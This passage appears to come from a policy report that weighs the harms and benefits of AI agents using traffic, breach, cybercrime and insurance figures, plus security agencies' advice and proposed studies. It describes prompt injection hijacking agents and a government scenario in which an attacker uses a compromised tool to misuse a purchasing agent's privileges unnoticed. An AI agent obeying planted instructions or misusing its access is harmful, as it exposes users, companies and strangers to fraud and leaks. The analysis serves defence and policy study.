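If agents were already doing large-scale damage, some of it should appear in national and industry totals, even where nobody traced the individual cases. Several companies and agencies publish figures on web traffic, exploited flaws, cybercrime and data breaches. All four have risen since 2024, and companies that sell security products often attribute the increases to AI. But these increases are evidence against agents only if agents caused them, and hardly any of the underlying records show whether an agent was involved.

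### Agents' share of web traffic

In June 2026 bots overtook people on the network of Cloudflare, which handles requests for millions of websites. Bots made 57.6% of requests, according to IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026). A bot is any program that visits websites, so the figure includes search engines and price scrapers as well as AI agents. Non-AI bots were already requesting more web pages than people at the start of 2025, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*. That year, AI bots made only 4.2% of page requests, and Google's main crawler, which Cloudflare counts separately, made another 4.5%.

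Much of the AI traffic comes from crawlers that copy pages to train models, which a ban on shopping agents would not affect. PPC Land (2026) reports that in early June training crawlers accounted for 50.6% "of the total" and search crawlers for 10.7%. Together these exceed the 57.4% of page requests that PPC Land attributes to bots of every kind, so they can't both be shares of all page requests and are probably shares of crawler traffic. That would fit Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026), where training accounts for 52% of crawler requests, up from 22% in spring 2025.

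The most direct count of agents comes from HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026). The company analyzed more than a quadrillion interactions at about 1,200 customers in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that traffic from agents that click links and fill out forms grew 7,851% in a year, or almost 80-fold. But in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026), HUMAN's chief executive put agents at only about 2% of the traffic the company observed. If both figures cover the same traffic, agents' share rose from roughly 0.03% to 2%. HUMAN's customers pay for protection against bots, so they may get more bot traffic than typical sites do.

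The pattern is less even on other networks. Cequence (2026), a security company, reports that traffic from AI crawlers and fetchers grew 21% a month between May and December 2025, which compounds to almost a fourfold increase. Fetchers retrieve a page when a user asks an AI system something, so they resemble agents more than crawlers do. Fetcher traffic on Akamai's network fell in the last quarter of 2025, while traffic from training crawlers rose sharply.

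Figures for malicious bots look more relevant to security, but they are harder to interpret. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts bots at 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. Malicious bots make up 40% of all internet traffic according to the title of Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026), but IET (2026) presents the 40% as a share of bot traffic, which would be only 21% of all traffic. Either figure depends on a judgement about which bots are malicious, and HUMAN acknowledges that a shopper's agent and a fraudster's can behave identically as they browse products and check out.

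Traffic is also a poor measure of the burden agents place on website owners. If a shop pays $1 for every 10,000 requests and each agent makes 50 requests while comparing prices, a thousand agents would cost the shop $5, which a single sale could easily cover. A volunteer-run wiki would pay the same $5 and earn nothing. In the German wiki case, the main burden was the loss of the moderator's evenings, which traffic counts don't include.

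Cloudflare found that sites barred AI crawlers completely more often than any other kind of bot in robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages bots may visit. This suggests that many site owners think AI crawlers take more from their sites than they give back. It is weaker evidence about shopping agents, which may make purchases for customers.

### How fast attackers exploit flaws

In *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for its annual study of breaches, the telecommunications company Verizon claims that AI is shrinking the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack "from months to mere hours". The release gives no yearly figures or number of flaws to support this.

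Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* tracks how fast organizations fix the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use. In 2025 the median organization had 16 of these flaws to fix, up from 11 the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43, and the share fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%.

Defenders repaired 63.7 million instances of these flaws before the government listed them, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share repaired that early fell from 17% to 12%.

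How long a system stays exposed depends on how fast attackers exploit a flaw and how fast defenders fix it. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw and defenders needed 32 days to fix it, which left the system exposed for two days. If attackers now need one day and defenders need 43, the system is exposed for 42 days. Of the 40 extra days, 29 come from faster attacks and 11 from slower repairs.

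For many flaws, however, attackers' speed hardly matters. Among the listed flaws with detectable attacks, nearly half were attacked almost every day. Four-fifths of that group dated from before 2024, so the owners of affected systems had about two years to act. Verizon also cites an analysis in which 29% of listed flaws were attacked before anyone had disclosed them, as happened with PHP2Shell in 2026. Faster patching after disclosure would not have prevented those first attacks.

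Exploited flaws started 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, up from 20% a year earlier. Verizon did not find that AI was involved in all of those breaches, though readers could infer this from the press release's phrase "in an AI world", which CGTN (2026) repeated. Part of the rise may reflect which breaches Verizon was able to study, because it had more contributors than before and collected more records in bulk from large extortion campaigns.

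Verizon examined AI's role using Anthropic's data on 793 attackers whom Anthropic had caught misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the break-in methods they sought help with, 44% were forms of phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Yet attackers' heavy use of AI for phishing did not raise phishing's share of breaches, which stayed at 16%. Fewer than 2.5% of all the techniques observed were rare, and Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the attackers as high or critical risks.

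Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate methods that defenders already knew how to detect. Its sample leaves out anyone who avoided detection or ran an open-weight model. Verizon also warned that AI was changing so quickly that this conclusion might be outdated by the time the study appeared. Even if AI has clearly sped up attacks since then, the harm would come mostly from attackers' own agents, so only part of it would count against ordinary use.

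### Reported cybercrime losses

The losses that victims report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center have risen every year since 2020, when they totaled $4.2 billion, according to the bureau's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Reported losses | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
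| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

The fastest growth came before AI agents were in common use. In the latest year, complaints rose from 859,532 to 1,008,597, more slowly than losses, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* (2026).

In 2025 the FBI began to label some complaints "AI Related". The label covered 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of the total. It means only that the complaint refers to artificial intelligence, so the count leaves out victims who never realized that a voice was fake and may include some who blamed AI wrongly. Because the label is new, there are no earlier figures to show a trend.

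About 71% of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. The FBI describes criminals using AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to make videos of celebrities endorsing fraudulent schemes. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the losses. These losses fell on people who may never have used an agent, but the crimes don't depend on hijacking anyone's agent.

Losses were much smaller in the categories closer to hijacking. AI-related complaints involved losses of $1.2 million for malware and $4.3 million for data breaches at organizations. Even these categories don't show whether an agent was involved. The FBI assigns each complaint a single type of crime, so it might record the hijacking of a shopping agent as card fraud or identity theft.

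The totals also omit many losses. The FBI counted only $32 million in losses from ransomware, because its figure excludes lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no amount. Verizon's review of 2025 puts the damage from a single ransomware attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at £1.9 billion. The attack stopped production for five weeks. If an agent caused a similar stoppage at an American factory, the FBI's total might barely change.

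### The frequency and cost of breaches

Verizon's latest report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, its most ever, but that number depends on how many records its contributors supply. The risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue explains in an appendix that the figures also don't give an organization's chance of a breach. Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches, for example, but that doesn't mean an organization has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack, because the data omit every organization that kept attackers out or never noticed them.

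One of Verizon's trends does bear on systemic risk, as suppliers or other outside companies played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% the year before. In one campaign, attackers stole access keys from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the sales software Salesforce, and used them to take data from the add-on's customers. An agent that holds keys to many companies' systems could expose those companies in the same way. But the rise reflects a growing dependence on suppliers of all kinds, and Verizon doesn't count agents separately.

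IBM publishes the best-known estimate of what a breach costs. Its global average fell from $4.88 million in 2024 to $4.44 million in 2025, then rose to a record $4.99 million in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), about 2% above the 2024 figure. For the 2026 study, which IBM sponsored, the Ponemon Institute examined breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026. The organizations came from 16 countries and 17 industries, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

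The organizations' own representatives estimated the costs. *Cost-of-Breach Disclosure* (2026), a guide to the previous year's edition, adds that the sample leans toward larger organizations and that the average excludes breaches of more than a million records. The average therefore omits the breaches that matter most for systemic risk.

According to IBM, one in four malicious breaches in the latest study was "AI-enabled", and these cost $6 million on average. Most involved deepfake impersonation or malware made with AI, so the term refers to attackers' use of AI, not victims'. The higher cost may be partly due to which industries attackers targeted. Financial services and energy companies had the highest concentration of AI-driven attacks, and breaches in financial services averaged $6.3 million.

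More than 20% of the organizations in the study reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. This figure is more relevant to agents, but it also includes breaches of chatbots and other software. The study covered only organizations that had suffered a breach, so the percentage doesn't apply to companies in general. If 5% of all companies had a breach in a year, for example, 20% of those would be 1% of all companies.

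The average cost of a breach can also fall while AI-enabled attacks become more common. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that the average in Britain fell to £3.13 million, even though 22% of organizations reported AI-generated attacks. IBM suggests that better security helped. Worldwide, breach costs were almost $2 million lower for companies that used AI and automation in their security work. Part of that gap may be because companies that can afford such tools are also better prepared in other ways.

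### Insurance and security budgets

Insurance prices could be more informative than warnings from vendors of bot protection, who may win customers by exaggerating the threat. An insurer that exaggerates the threat will lose customers to cheaper rivals, and one that underestimates it will have to pay claims that its premiums don't cover.

A high premium for AI risks, or a refusal to cover them, doesn't prove that the average loss is high. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 because of an agent. The expected loss is $1,000 per firm. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all the firms can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely have more than 20. If all the firms use the same agent and a single flaw would cause all of them to lose money at once, the expected loss is still $1,000 per firm, but the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $100 million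 in one year. It might charge much more in the second case, or exclude the risk.

An insurer may exclude AI from a policy because the risk is systemic, because it has too little data to set a price, or because it wants to sell separate cover for AI. A low premium doesn't necessarily mean low risk, since insurers sometimes cut prices to win business. Premiums also won't reflect strangers' losses unless the law makes deployers pay for them.

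Insurance claims would be better evidence than premiums, because an insurer normally investigates before it pays and may learn whether an agent was involved. Verizon gets records from insurance brokers and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. But it combines them with records from forensic firms and police, and publishes no separate figures for claims that involve agents.

Security spending also shows how seriously companies take a risk. In a follow-up to IBM's 2026 study, Ponemon asked organizations about the hacking abilities of the newest AI models, and 85% said they planned to spend more on security because of what they had learned about the models. In the original study, only 64% planned to spend more after a breach. The two groups differ, because 456 of the original 602 organizations answered the follow-up and only 356 of those had heard about the models. Both figures also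 measure planned rather than actual spending, and the study's sponsor sells security services.

If companies do spend the money, none of the loss figures will include that cost of AI. Suppose 100,000 companies each spent an extra $20,000 a year and prevented every additional attack. Together they would spend $2 billion a year, but the totals for crime and breaches would not change.

### Surveys of access and demand

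Choi cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that promotes cloud security. Of the organizations surveyed, 74% gave agents more privileges than necessary, 79% said agents created access routes that were hard to monitor, and only 22% applied their access rules consistently.

These answers support critics who say that many companies neglect least privilege. But the survey counts organizations, not agents, so a company with one agent that can read an unneeded folder counts the same as one that has given 100 agents administrator passwords. An auditor could compare each agent's permissions with those it used over a month, which would show how common the problem is and how much damage it could do.

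Choi also cites a 2025 IBM finding that 97% of organizations with AI-related security incidents lacked proper AI access controls. This finding alone does not show that the missing controls caused the incidents, because organizations without incidents may have lacked them just as often.

The comparison depends on how common controls are among organizations without incidents. In India, only 37% of organizations in IBM's study had controls, according to Security Today's *India records highest average cost of a data breach* (2025). If the same share of organizations without incidents had controls everywhere, the odds of an incident would be about 19 times as high without controls as with them. If only 10% had controls, the odds would be 3.6 times as high.

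Even a ratio of 19 would not prove that controls prevent incidents. Companies that rush to adopt AI may have both more incidents and fewer controls. People who have just dealt with an incident may also judge their company's controls more harshly. Security Today reports that organizations with AI-related breaches were a small part of the sample, so the 97% comes from relatively few cases. Good access controls probably do help, but the reasons to think so come mainly from how agents work.

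Workers' use of AI gives some idea of demand. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices in 2025, up from 15% a year earlier. Its press release describes all of this use as unapproved, but the full report's figure includes approved use. Separately, 67% of users reached AI services through accounts their employer didn't control.

People who use AI without being told to, and sometimes against the rules, presumably find it useful. Most of this use may involve chatbots, though, so it doesn't show how many people want software that acts for them. Some of the risk also falls on others. Verizon examined attempts to send protected data to outside AI services and found that source code was the most common type. An employee who pastes in a client's file to save an hour exposes the client to the risk of a leak. An opinion poll that asked only whether people liked using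 agents would also miss the effects on others, so pollsters should also ask people how they feel about other people's agents reading their messages.

### Incident databases and the missing denominator

Incident databases are meant to record what the totals miss. One entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI-Driven Bot Attacks Surge 12.5x, Dominate Internet Traffic in 2025* (2026), is based on an industry report by the technology company Thales that covers a whole year of bot traffic. In a simple count of entries, a year of attacks across the world would be one incident, while the German wiki case would be at least three.

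Verizon applies stricter rules. It counts only confirmed security incidents with enough detail to classify, and excludes cases that affect only individuals. If a thief hijacked a shopping agent that someone used at home, the case would not appear in its data. Verizon classifies attackers' targets as servers, people, user devices, network equipment or storage media, with no separate category for agents, so a company's hijacked support agent might appear as a compromised server.

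Reporting laws fill only some of these gaps. Data-breach laws generally apply when personal information leaks, whatever the cause. They don't cover an agent that cancels a stranger's booking or fills a wiki with spam, and a company that reports a leak may not have to mention that an agent was involved. Reports to the FBI's complaint center are voluntary.

Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show whether agents are becoming safer without the number of tasks they carried out. Suppose agents harm outsiders 50 times in the first half of a year and 100 times in the second, while their tasks increase from 1 billion to 4 billion. The number of incidents doubles, which matters to the people harmed, but the rate halves, from 0.05 to 0.025 incidents per million tasks. Nobody publishes this rate, although agent makers could count the tasks from their own records. They would also have to weight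 the harms, because losing a place in a gym class is much less serious than losing a month of production.

### What the totals could hide

None of the loss figures covers the period since Muse and Dots brought agents to millions of consumers in September 2026. The FBI's data end in December 2025, Verizon's in October 2025 and IBM's in February 2026. We can learn about AI-assisted crime in 2025 from these figures, but almost nothing about the products now at the center of the dispute.

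These figures do count against one strong version of the critics' claim, that agents were already responsible for most online crime. Even if victims failed to notice AI's role in three out of four cases, AI-related losses would be about $3.6 billion, or 17% of the FBI's 2025 total, and most of that would still come from scams.

Future totals may not settle the question either, because agents could do more harm than good for years before it was clear from the totals. In the earlier example, an agent was worth $130 a year to each of 10 million users, so the break-even loss was $1.3 billion. If agents caused that much harm to outsiders, and victims reported all of it, they would add about 6% to the FBI's 2025 total. Annual growth has varied between 21% and 33% over the past three years, so an extra 6% would be hard to notice. Raising growth from 26% to an unmistakable 50% would take about $5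 billion in losses, or $500 per user, which is almost four times the benefit.

A few years without a systemic failure are also weak evidence that the risk is low. If a failure that spread through millions of agents had a 5% chance of happening each year, there would still be about an 86% chance of seeing none in three years. The existing totals therefore neither support nor refute Whittaker's claim about agents.

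## Weighing particular uses, and the studies that could settle the balance

National totals may take years to show whether agents do more harm than good, but companies have to decide now whether to allow them. Several security bodies have published advice, most of it cautious.

### Advice to block or limit agents

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner told companies to block AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas. Its analysts feared that planted instructions would hijack the browser's agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. They also warned that an agent might book the wrong flights, enter a password on a phishing site, send company data to the browser maker's cloud, or complete an employee's security training for them.

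Gartner said companies could allow these browsers if they assessed the AI service behind the browser, found its security acceptable, and taught staff to keep sensitive pages closed while using it. In TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*, Will Tran of the security company Spin.AI calls this assessment "extremely challenging" because vendors won't let customers audit their models. Few companies could therefore make much use of the exception.

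Gartner does not appear to have withdrawn the advice, but its analysts now talk more about managing agents. In April 2026 one of them, Max Goss, said that blocking agents "is not a long-term solution" because employees will turn to unapproved tools (Gartner, 2026). He was talking about agents in general and did not mention the browser advice. Gartner also expects the average large company to have more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, although only 13% of organizations think they have the right controls.

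Dennis Xu, who co-wrote the browser advice, said in June that indirect prompt injection is hard to automate, since someone has to plant each malicious page or email by hand (Gartner, 2026). This claim is doubtful for email, which spammers have sent in bulk for decades, and OpenAI's GPT-Red shows that software can write the attacks too.

In May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published broader joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend that organizations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, because the organization might be able to simplify or drop it.

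The agencies illustrate the danger with an invented company that uses an agent to approve purchases and deal with suppliers:

1. To save time, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent.
2. Other agents start to rely on the purchasing agent's decisions without checking them.
3. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses. Through that tool, the attacker can use the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, and no alarm goes off.
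4. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so the company is slow to notice.

The company could have limited the damage from this confused deputy at several points. If the agent could only draft payments to suppliers already on a list, for example, the attacker could not have sent money to a new account.

The scenario also shows a weakness in the "low-risk" rule. The tool that let the attacker in was itself low-risk, and the company might have approved it under that rule. A company that follows the rule therefore has to consider everything a tool can reach through the agents connected to it, as well as what the tool itself does.

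The agencies acknowledge the "powerful automation benefits" of agents but ask operators to be diligent "lest the agents cause more harm than good". In June the leaders of the five countries' cyber agencies warned about attacks using the most capable AI models. Berger (2026), in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*, reports that they also encouraged companies to adopt AI.

### Objections to the advice

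One objection to a ban is that employees will keep using the tools without their employer's knowledge. Randolph Barr of Cequence predicts in *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?* (Alger, 2025) that employees will try AI browsers at home and then use them at work on their own devices. This is plausible, since Verizon found that most people who used AI at work did so through accounts their employer didn't control.

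A ban can still reduce the risk if it stops enough people from using agents. Suppose 400 employees would use an approved browser agent, but only 50 would secretly use one after a ban. The ban makes the company safer unless each secret user poses more than eight times the risk of an approved user. Goss says unapproved tools present "far greater risks", but Gartner gives no figure. How much riskier they are probably depends on whether they can reach the company's systems from a personal device.

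Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* makes a different objection, that companies can block Comet but not the agents inside Microsoft Office, Slack and Zoom. That is a good reason to worry about those agents too, but blocking the browser can still remove a serious danger, because a browser agent might have access to the company's bank account when an agent in Slack may not.

Such advice also covers the risks of agents but leaves out the benefits people lose by avoiding them. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees whose time is worth $30 an hour, and a browser agent would save each of them ten minutes a week. Banning the agent would cost the company $260,000 a year in lost time. If a breach costs $4.99 million, the average in IBM's latest study, the ban pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by at least 5.2 percentage points. The head of security may never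 make this comparison, because people blame security staff for breaches but rarely for lost time.

That bias toward caution isn't always a mistake. The company's own calculation leaves out the losses that customers and strangers suffer, so advice that seems too strict for the company may be about right for society.

The forgone benefits may also be small. Moore (2026) reports in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* that only 3% of organizations say they have met their goals for productivity and savings from AI. But a company that hoped to save 30% and saved 10% would have missed its goal and still gained a lot. The figure also covers all kinds of AI, not just agents.

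### A break-even estimate

The same comparison can cover all users together. If 10 million people each save an hour a week with an agent, and their time is worth $30 an hour, the gain is $15.6 billion a year. Much of that gain may not be real, because people overestimate the time they save, spend some of it checking the agent's work, or could have saved most of it with a chatbot. If only a tenth is real, each user gains six minutes a week, worth $156 a year, and the total is $1.56 billion.

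Now suppose the main danger is a single disaster on the scale of NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 from an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It stopped work at companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya did not involve AI, but an attack on a popular agent might spread the same way, through software that many companies trust.

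The agents' benefits are used up when

*U* × *b* = Δ*p* × *L*

where *U* is the number of users, *b* is the real yearly benefit to each, *L* is the cost of the disaster, and Δ*p* is the amount by which agents raise its yearly probability. With the figures above, Δ*p* is 15.6 percentage points. If such disasters already had a 10% chance of happening each year, or about one a decade, agents would have to raise the chance to 25.6%, or about one every four years, before they did more harm than good.

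The table shows how this threshold changes with the benefit and the size of the disaster, assuming at most one disaster a year.

| Real time saved per user per week | Yearly benefit | Break-even rise for a $1 billion disaster | For a $10 billion disaster | For a $100 billion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $15.6 billion | None is high enough | None is high enough | 15.6 points |
| 6 minutes | $1.56 billion | None is high enough | 15.6 points | 1.56 points |
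| 36 seconds | $156 million | 15.6 points | 1.56 points | 0.16 points |

Ordinary losses matter much less unless they are far higher than in the earlier examples. If prompt injection also costs each user $21 a year, as in the example with GPT-6 Sol, the threshold for a $10 billion disaster falls only from 15.6 to 13.5 points.

A tenfold error in the benefit changes the result as much as a tenfold error in the cost of the disaster, so the most uncertain input matters most. The number of users is known fairly well, and the value of an hour is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of three or four. The time saved could be an hour a week or less than a minute, but a good trial could narrow that range within months. The added chance of a disaster might be 0.01 percentage points or 10, a thousandfold range, and no trial can measure it directly. If agents raised the chance from 5% to 10% a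 year, the average number of disasters in a decade would rise from 0.5 to one, which is too small a difference to detect.

Limiting the size of a disaster is easier than estimating its probability. If no agent can spend more than $100 without approval, a thief who hijacks all 10 million agents at once can steal at most $1 billion. That is less than the $1.56 billion benefit, so even one such theft every year would leave people better off overall. The limit doesn't protect against leaked messages, though, and it fails if the attacker can also fake the approval.

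The balance can also change as agents spread. Alger quotes a warning by the security company Guardio Labs that "breaking one AI model could mean compromising millions of users simultaneously". A disaster would therefore be bigger with more users, and probably more likely, because a popular agent attracts more attackers. Suppose that with 10 million users, there is a 5% chance each year of a $10 billion disaster, and that both the chance and the cost grow in proportion to the number of users.

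| Users | Yearly benefit | Yearly chance of disaster | Cost of disaster | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1.56 billion | 5% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 20 million | $3.12 billion | 10% | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 40 million | $6.24 billion | 20% | $40 billion | $8 billion |

Agents are worthwhile here at 10 or 20 million users but not at 40 million. The net benefit to society peaks at about 16 million, because beyond that number each new user adds more to the expected loss than to the benefit. Choi's model leaves this effect out. Spreading users across several unrelated agents would reduce this risk, since an attack on one agent might not work on the others.

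### The four uses compared

An overall estimate hides large differences between uses. The table compares the four main ones.

| Use | Evidence of benefit | What the agent can reach | Can people undo the damage? | Who else may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Good for code written, weaker for finished software | Project files and commands, sometimes passwords | Usually for bad code, but not for leaked passwords | Everyone who installs the software |
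| Business-process agent | Fair, but mostly from tools that came before agents | Company and customer records, sometimes payments | Often for payments, but not for leaked records | Customers and suppliers |
| Browser agent | Mostly usage figures | Whatever the user's accounts allow | Often for purchases, rarely for sent messages | Websites and their other customers |
| Assistant in the operating system | Very little | Potentially everything on the screen | Rarely | Everyone who writes to the user |

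**Coding agents** have the strongest case. Software teams keep every earlier version of their code, so they can undo a bad change in minutes if they haven't released it. The agent can do most of its work on a disposable machine that holds no passwords, and it loses little usefulness there because writing and testing code doesn't require the developer's email or bank account. The main danger to outsiders comes at release, when a bad update can reach thousands of computers, as it did with Cline. A firm can let an agent write code freely and still require a person to publish it. Whittaker's claim is hardest to defend for agents that work this way, and easier to defend for those that publish without review.

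**Business-process agents** vary more, and what they can access usually matters more than their task. Suppose an agent answers 50,000 customers a year and saves the firm $4 each time, or $200,000 in total. If it can read all 500,000 customer records and a leak costs customers $10 per record, one attack could cost them $5 million. A 4% chance of such an attack each year would cancel the benefit. If the agent can open only the record of the customer it is talking to, an attacker who hijacks 100 conversations gets 100 records, and customers lose $1,000.

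This restriction has to apply to every request. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that sorts support tickets checks permissions at startup and then keeps relying on the result. An attacker who has taken over a scheduling tool uses those old permissions to manage customers' accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

**Browser agents** are harder to judge because nobody has good figures on what they add for consumers. Comparing prices without logging in puts little at risk. A purchase with a one-time card number is also fairly safe, because the buyer can often return the goods or dispute the charge. A bank transfer or an email to the wrong person is much harder to take back. A browser agent could reasonably compare prices and make such purchases without asking, but request approval for a transfer and show the user an email before sending it. Even with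 these limits, a small errand can harm a stranger, as in the case of Andrew's gym class, so agent makers should also train agents not to exploit flaws they find.

**Assistants in the operating system** have the weakest case when they can read every app. Suppose such an assistant is worth $26 a year more to its user than a chatbot, and it can read messages from 100 friends and colleagues. If each of them bears an expected loss of more than 26 cents a year, the assistant does more harm than good, even if it never harms its user. Nobody knows whether the actual loss is above that. But these people haven't agreed to the risk, and nobody can make a leaked message private again. Signal has asked that agents stay out of an app until its developer allows them in. This would remove much of the risk and still let the assistant handle calendars, maps and settings.

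That rule would be a real loss for people who can't see the screen or use a mouse. An exception could let them turn on access to a private app themselves, perhaps with a notice to the people they are talking to. The benefit to these users is much larger than $26, so the same risk to their contacts may be justified.

These judgments would change with the agent's settings. A coding agent that runs on a laptop full of company passwords may be more dangerous than an assistant that can read only one calendar. The agencies recommend classifying each action by its likely impact, probability and whether it can be undone, which is more useful than one verdict on each type of product.

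### When to wait

The risk of damage that can't be undone is a reason to wait even when the expected benefit is larger than the expected loss. A company can release its agent a year later, but it can't take back a million private messages that the agent has leaked. The agencies therefore want organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature.

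But waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. Suppose an agent would bring benefits worth $1.56 billion a year for five years, but has a 30% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause $10 billion of permanent damage in its first year of general use. After the damage, the maker would fix the flaw and the benefits would continue.

| Choice | Benefits over five years | Expected damage | Net gain |
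|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | $7.8 billion | $3.0 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Wait a year, with tests that find half of such flaws | $6.2 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Wait a year, with tests that find all of them | $6.2 billion | None | $6.2 billion |
| Release to a tenth of users for a year, then to everyone | $6.4 billion | $0.6 billion | $5.8 billion |

The last row assumes that a limited release has a 90% chance of exposing the flaw while causing a tenth of the damage. Otherwise the flaw survives and does its full damage in the second year. A limited release does better than waiting with mediocre tests because real attackers and users find problems that testers miss. If people could recover 90% of the damage, releasing to everyone at once would bring $7.5 billion and beat every other choice.

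The agencies recommend something close to a limited release. They want organizations to increase an agent's access and independence in stages, and to evaluate it continuously to decide when to go further or pull back. This method works best for flaws that show up at a small scale, and is less reliable against an attacker who finds a flaw early and waits to exploit it until millions of people have the agent.

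Delay has drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Gartner expected that just understanding the risks of AI browsers would take "years, not months", according to Thurrott's *Gartner*. At $1.56 billion a year, three years of waiting would cost $4.7 billion, almost half as much as NotPetya. Defenders would also lose time if a delay covered agents that find and repair flaws. If only careful companies waited, they might lose customers to careless ones.

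A delay can also go on indefinitely. In June the leaders of the five countries' agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). If a product changes every few months but takes years to understand, a company that waits until it fully understands the risks will never release it. It would do better to choose a test in advance, such as an attack success rate below a certain level for an agent with no access to payments, and release the agent when it passes.

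### Comparing people with and without agents

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could find out. The most direct approach is to compare people who have an agent with similar people who don't yet have one, which staggered releases make possible. OpenAI released Dots in Europe about three months later than elsewhere. Researchers could check whether stolen accounts and card fraud grew faster during those months in countries that already had Dots than in Europe.

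National figures would be too coarse to show the effect of agents. If 3% of adults had an agent and it raised their rate of fraud by half, the national total would rise by only 1.5%, which could easily have other causes. Attacks also cross borders, so a hijacked American agent might harm a British website and make the two countries' figures more alike.

A better study would randomize a waiting list. An agent maker could give a million subscribers access now and another million access in six months. If 1% of people normally suffer fraud each year, each group would have about 5,000 cases over the six months. An extra 300 cases among the people with agents, or 6%, would be too many to put down to chance. At $500 a case, they would cost 15 cents per user, which is trivial next to a real benefit of $78 over the same period. Fraud would have to increase far more, or each case would have to cost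 much more, for users' own losses to outweigh that benefit.

The waiting list would miss most harm to outsiders, because a shop or a friend could lose money whichever group they were in. Researchers could measure some of this harm by asking shops, banks and users' contacts to report problems, and matching the reports to the two groups without revealing names. No company has published such a comparison, and agent makers may be reluctant to run a study that could embarrass them or to keep paying customers waiting. He and colleagues have used the different dates on which developers adopted AI to estimate its effect on output, and a firm with good security records could use the same method to estimate its effect on leaks and break-ins.

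### Harms per million tasks

If agent makers published how often their products cause harm per million tasks, that rate could be compared with the rate for people or older software doing the same tasks. A higher rate for agents would favor the critics, and a lower one would favor the defenders.

Few users will report harm to strangers, so outside auditors would need to inspect a random sample of tasks. Suppose they check 100,000 and find no harm to outsiders. By the rule of thumb for samples with no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per million. If 10 million users each give an agent ten tasks a week, that would allow up to 156,000 harmful tasks a year. The $1.56 billion benefit would then outweigh the harm unless the average harmful task cost more than $10,000.

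Auditors could learn more with the same effort by looking mainly at risky tasks, such as those in which an agent encountered an error, changed a setting or wrote to a stranger. But this would require looking through users' private messages and purchases. Some harms also don't show up in the agent's own logs, as in the agencies' purchasing scenario, where every entry looked legitimate.

OpenAI's review of its internal runs is a start. To produce a useful rate, the company would also have to publish how many of those runs had internet access and apply the same method to the products it sells.

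### Decoys that count real attacks

The earlier estimates of losses from prompt injection depended on an invented figure for the share of pages that carry an attack. Researchers could measure that share with decoys. They could set up realistic mailboxes, shop pages and forums where strangers can post, then count how many messages contain instructions aimed at agents. They could also send decoy agents with fake accounts across the web to see who tries to hijack them. If someone later used a fake card number that only one decoy had held, the researchers would know which page was used to steal it.

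Even a modest study could be informative. In a million randomly chosen pages, researchers would expect to find one attack if the rate is one in a million, and 100 if it is one in 10,000. At the earlier figures of 100 pages a day, a 1% success rate and a $200 loss, losses from prompt injection would cancel out a benefit of $156 a year only if about one page in 470 carried an attack. A rate near that level would strongly favor the critics, while a rate below one in 10,000 would favor the defenders, at least for ordinary losses.

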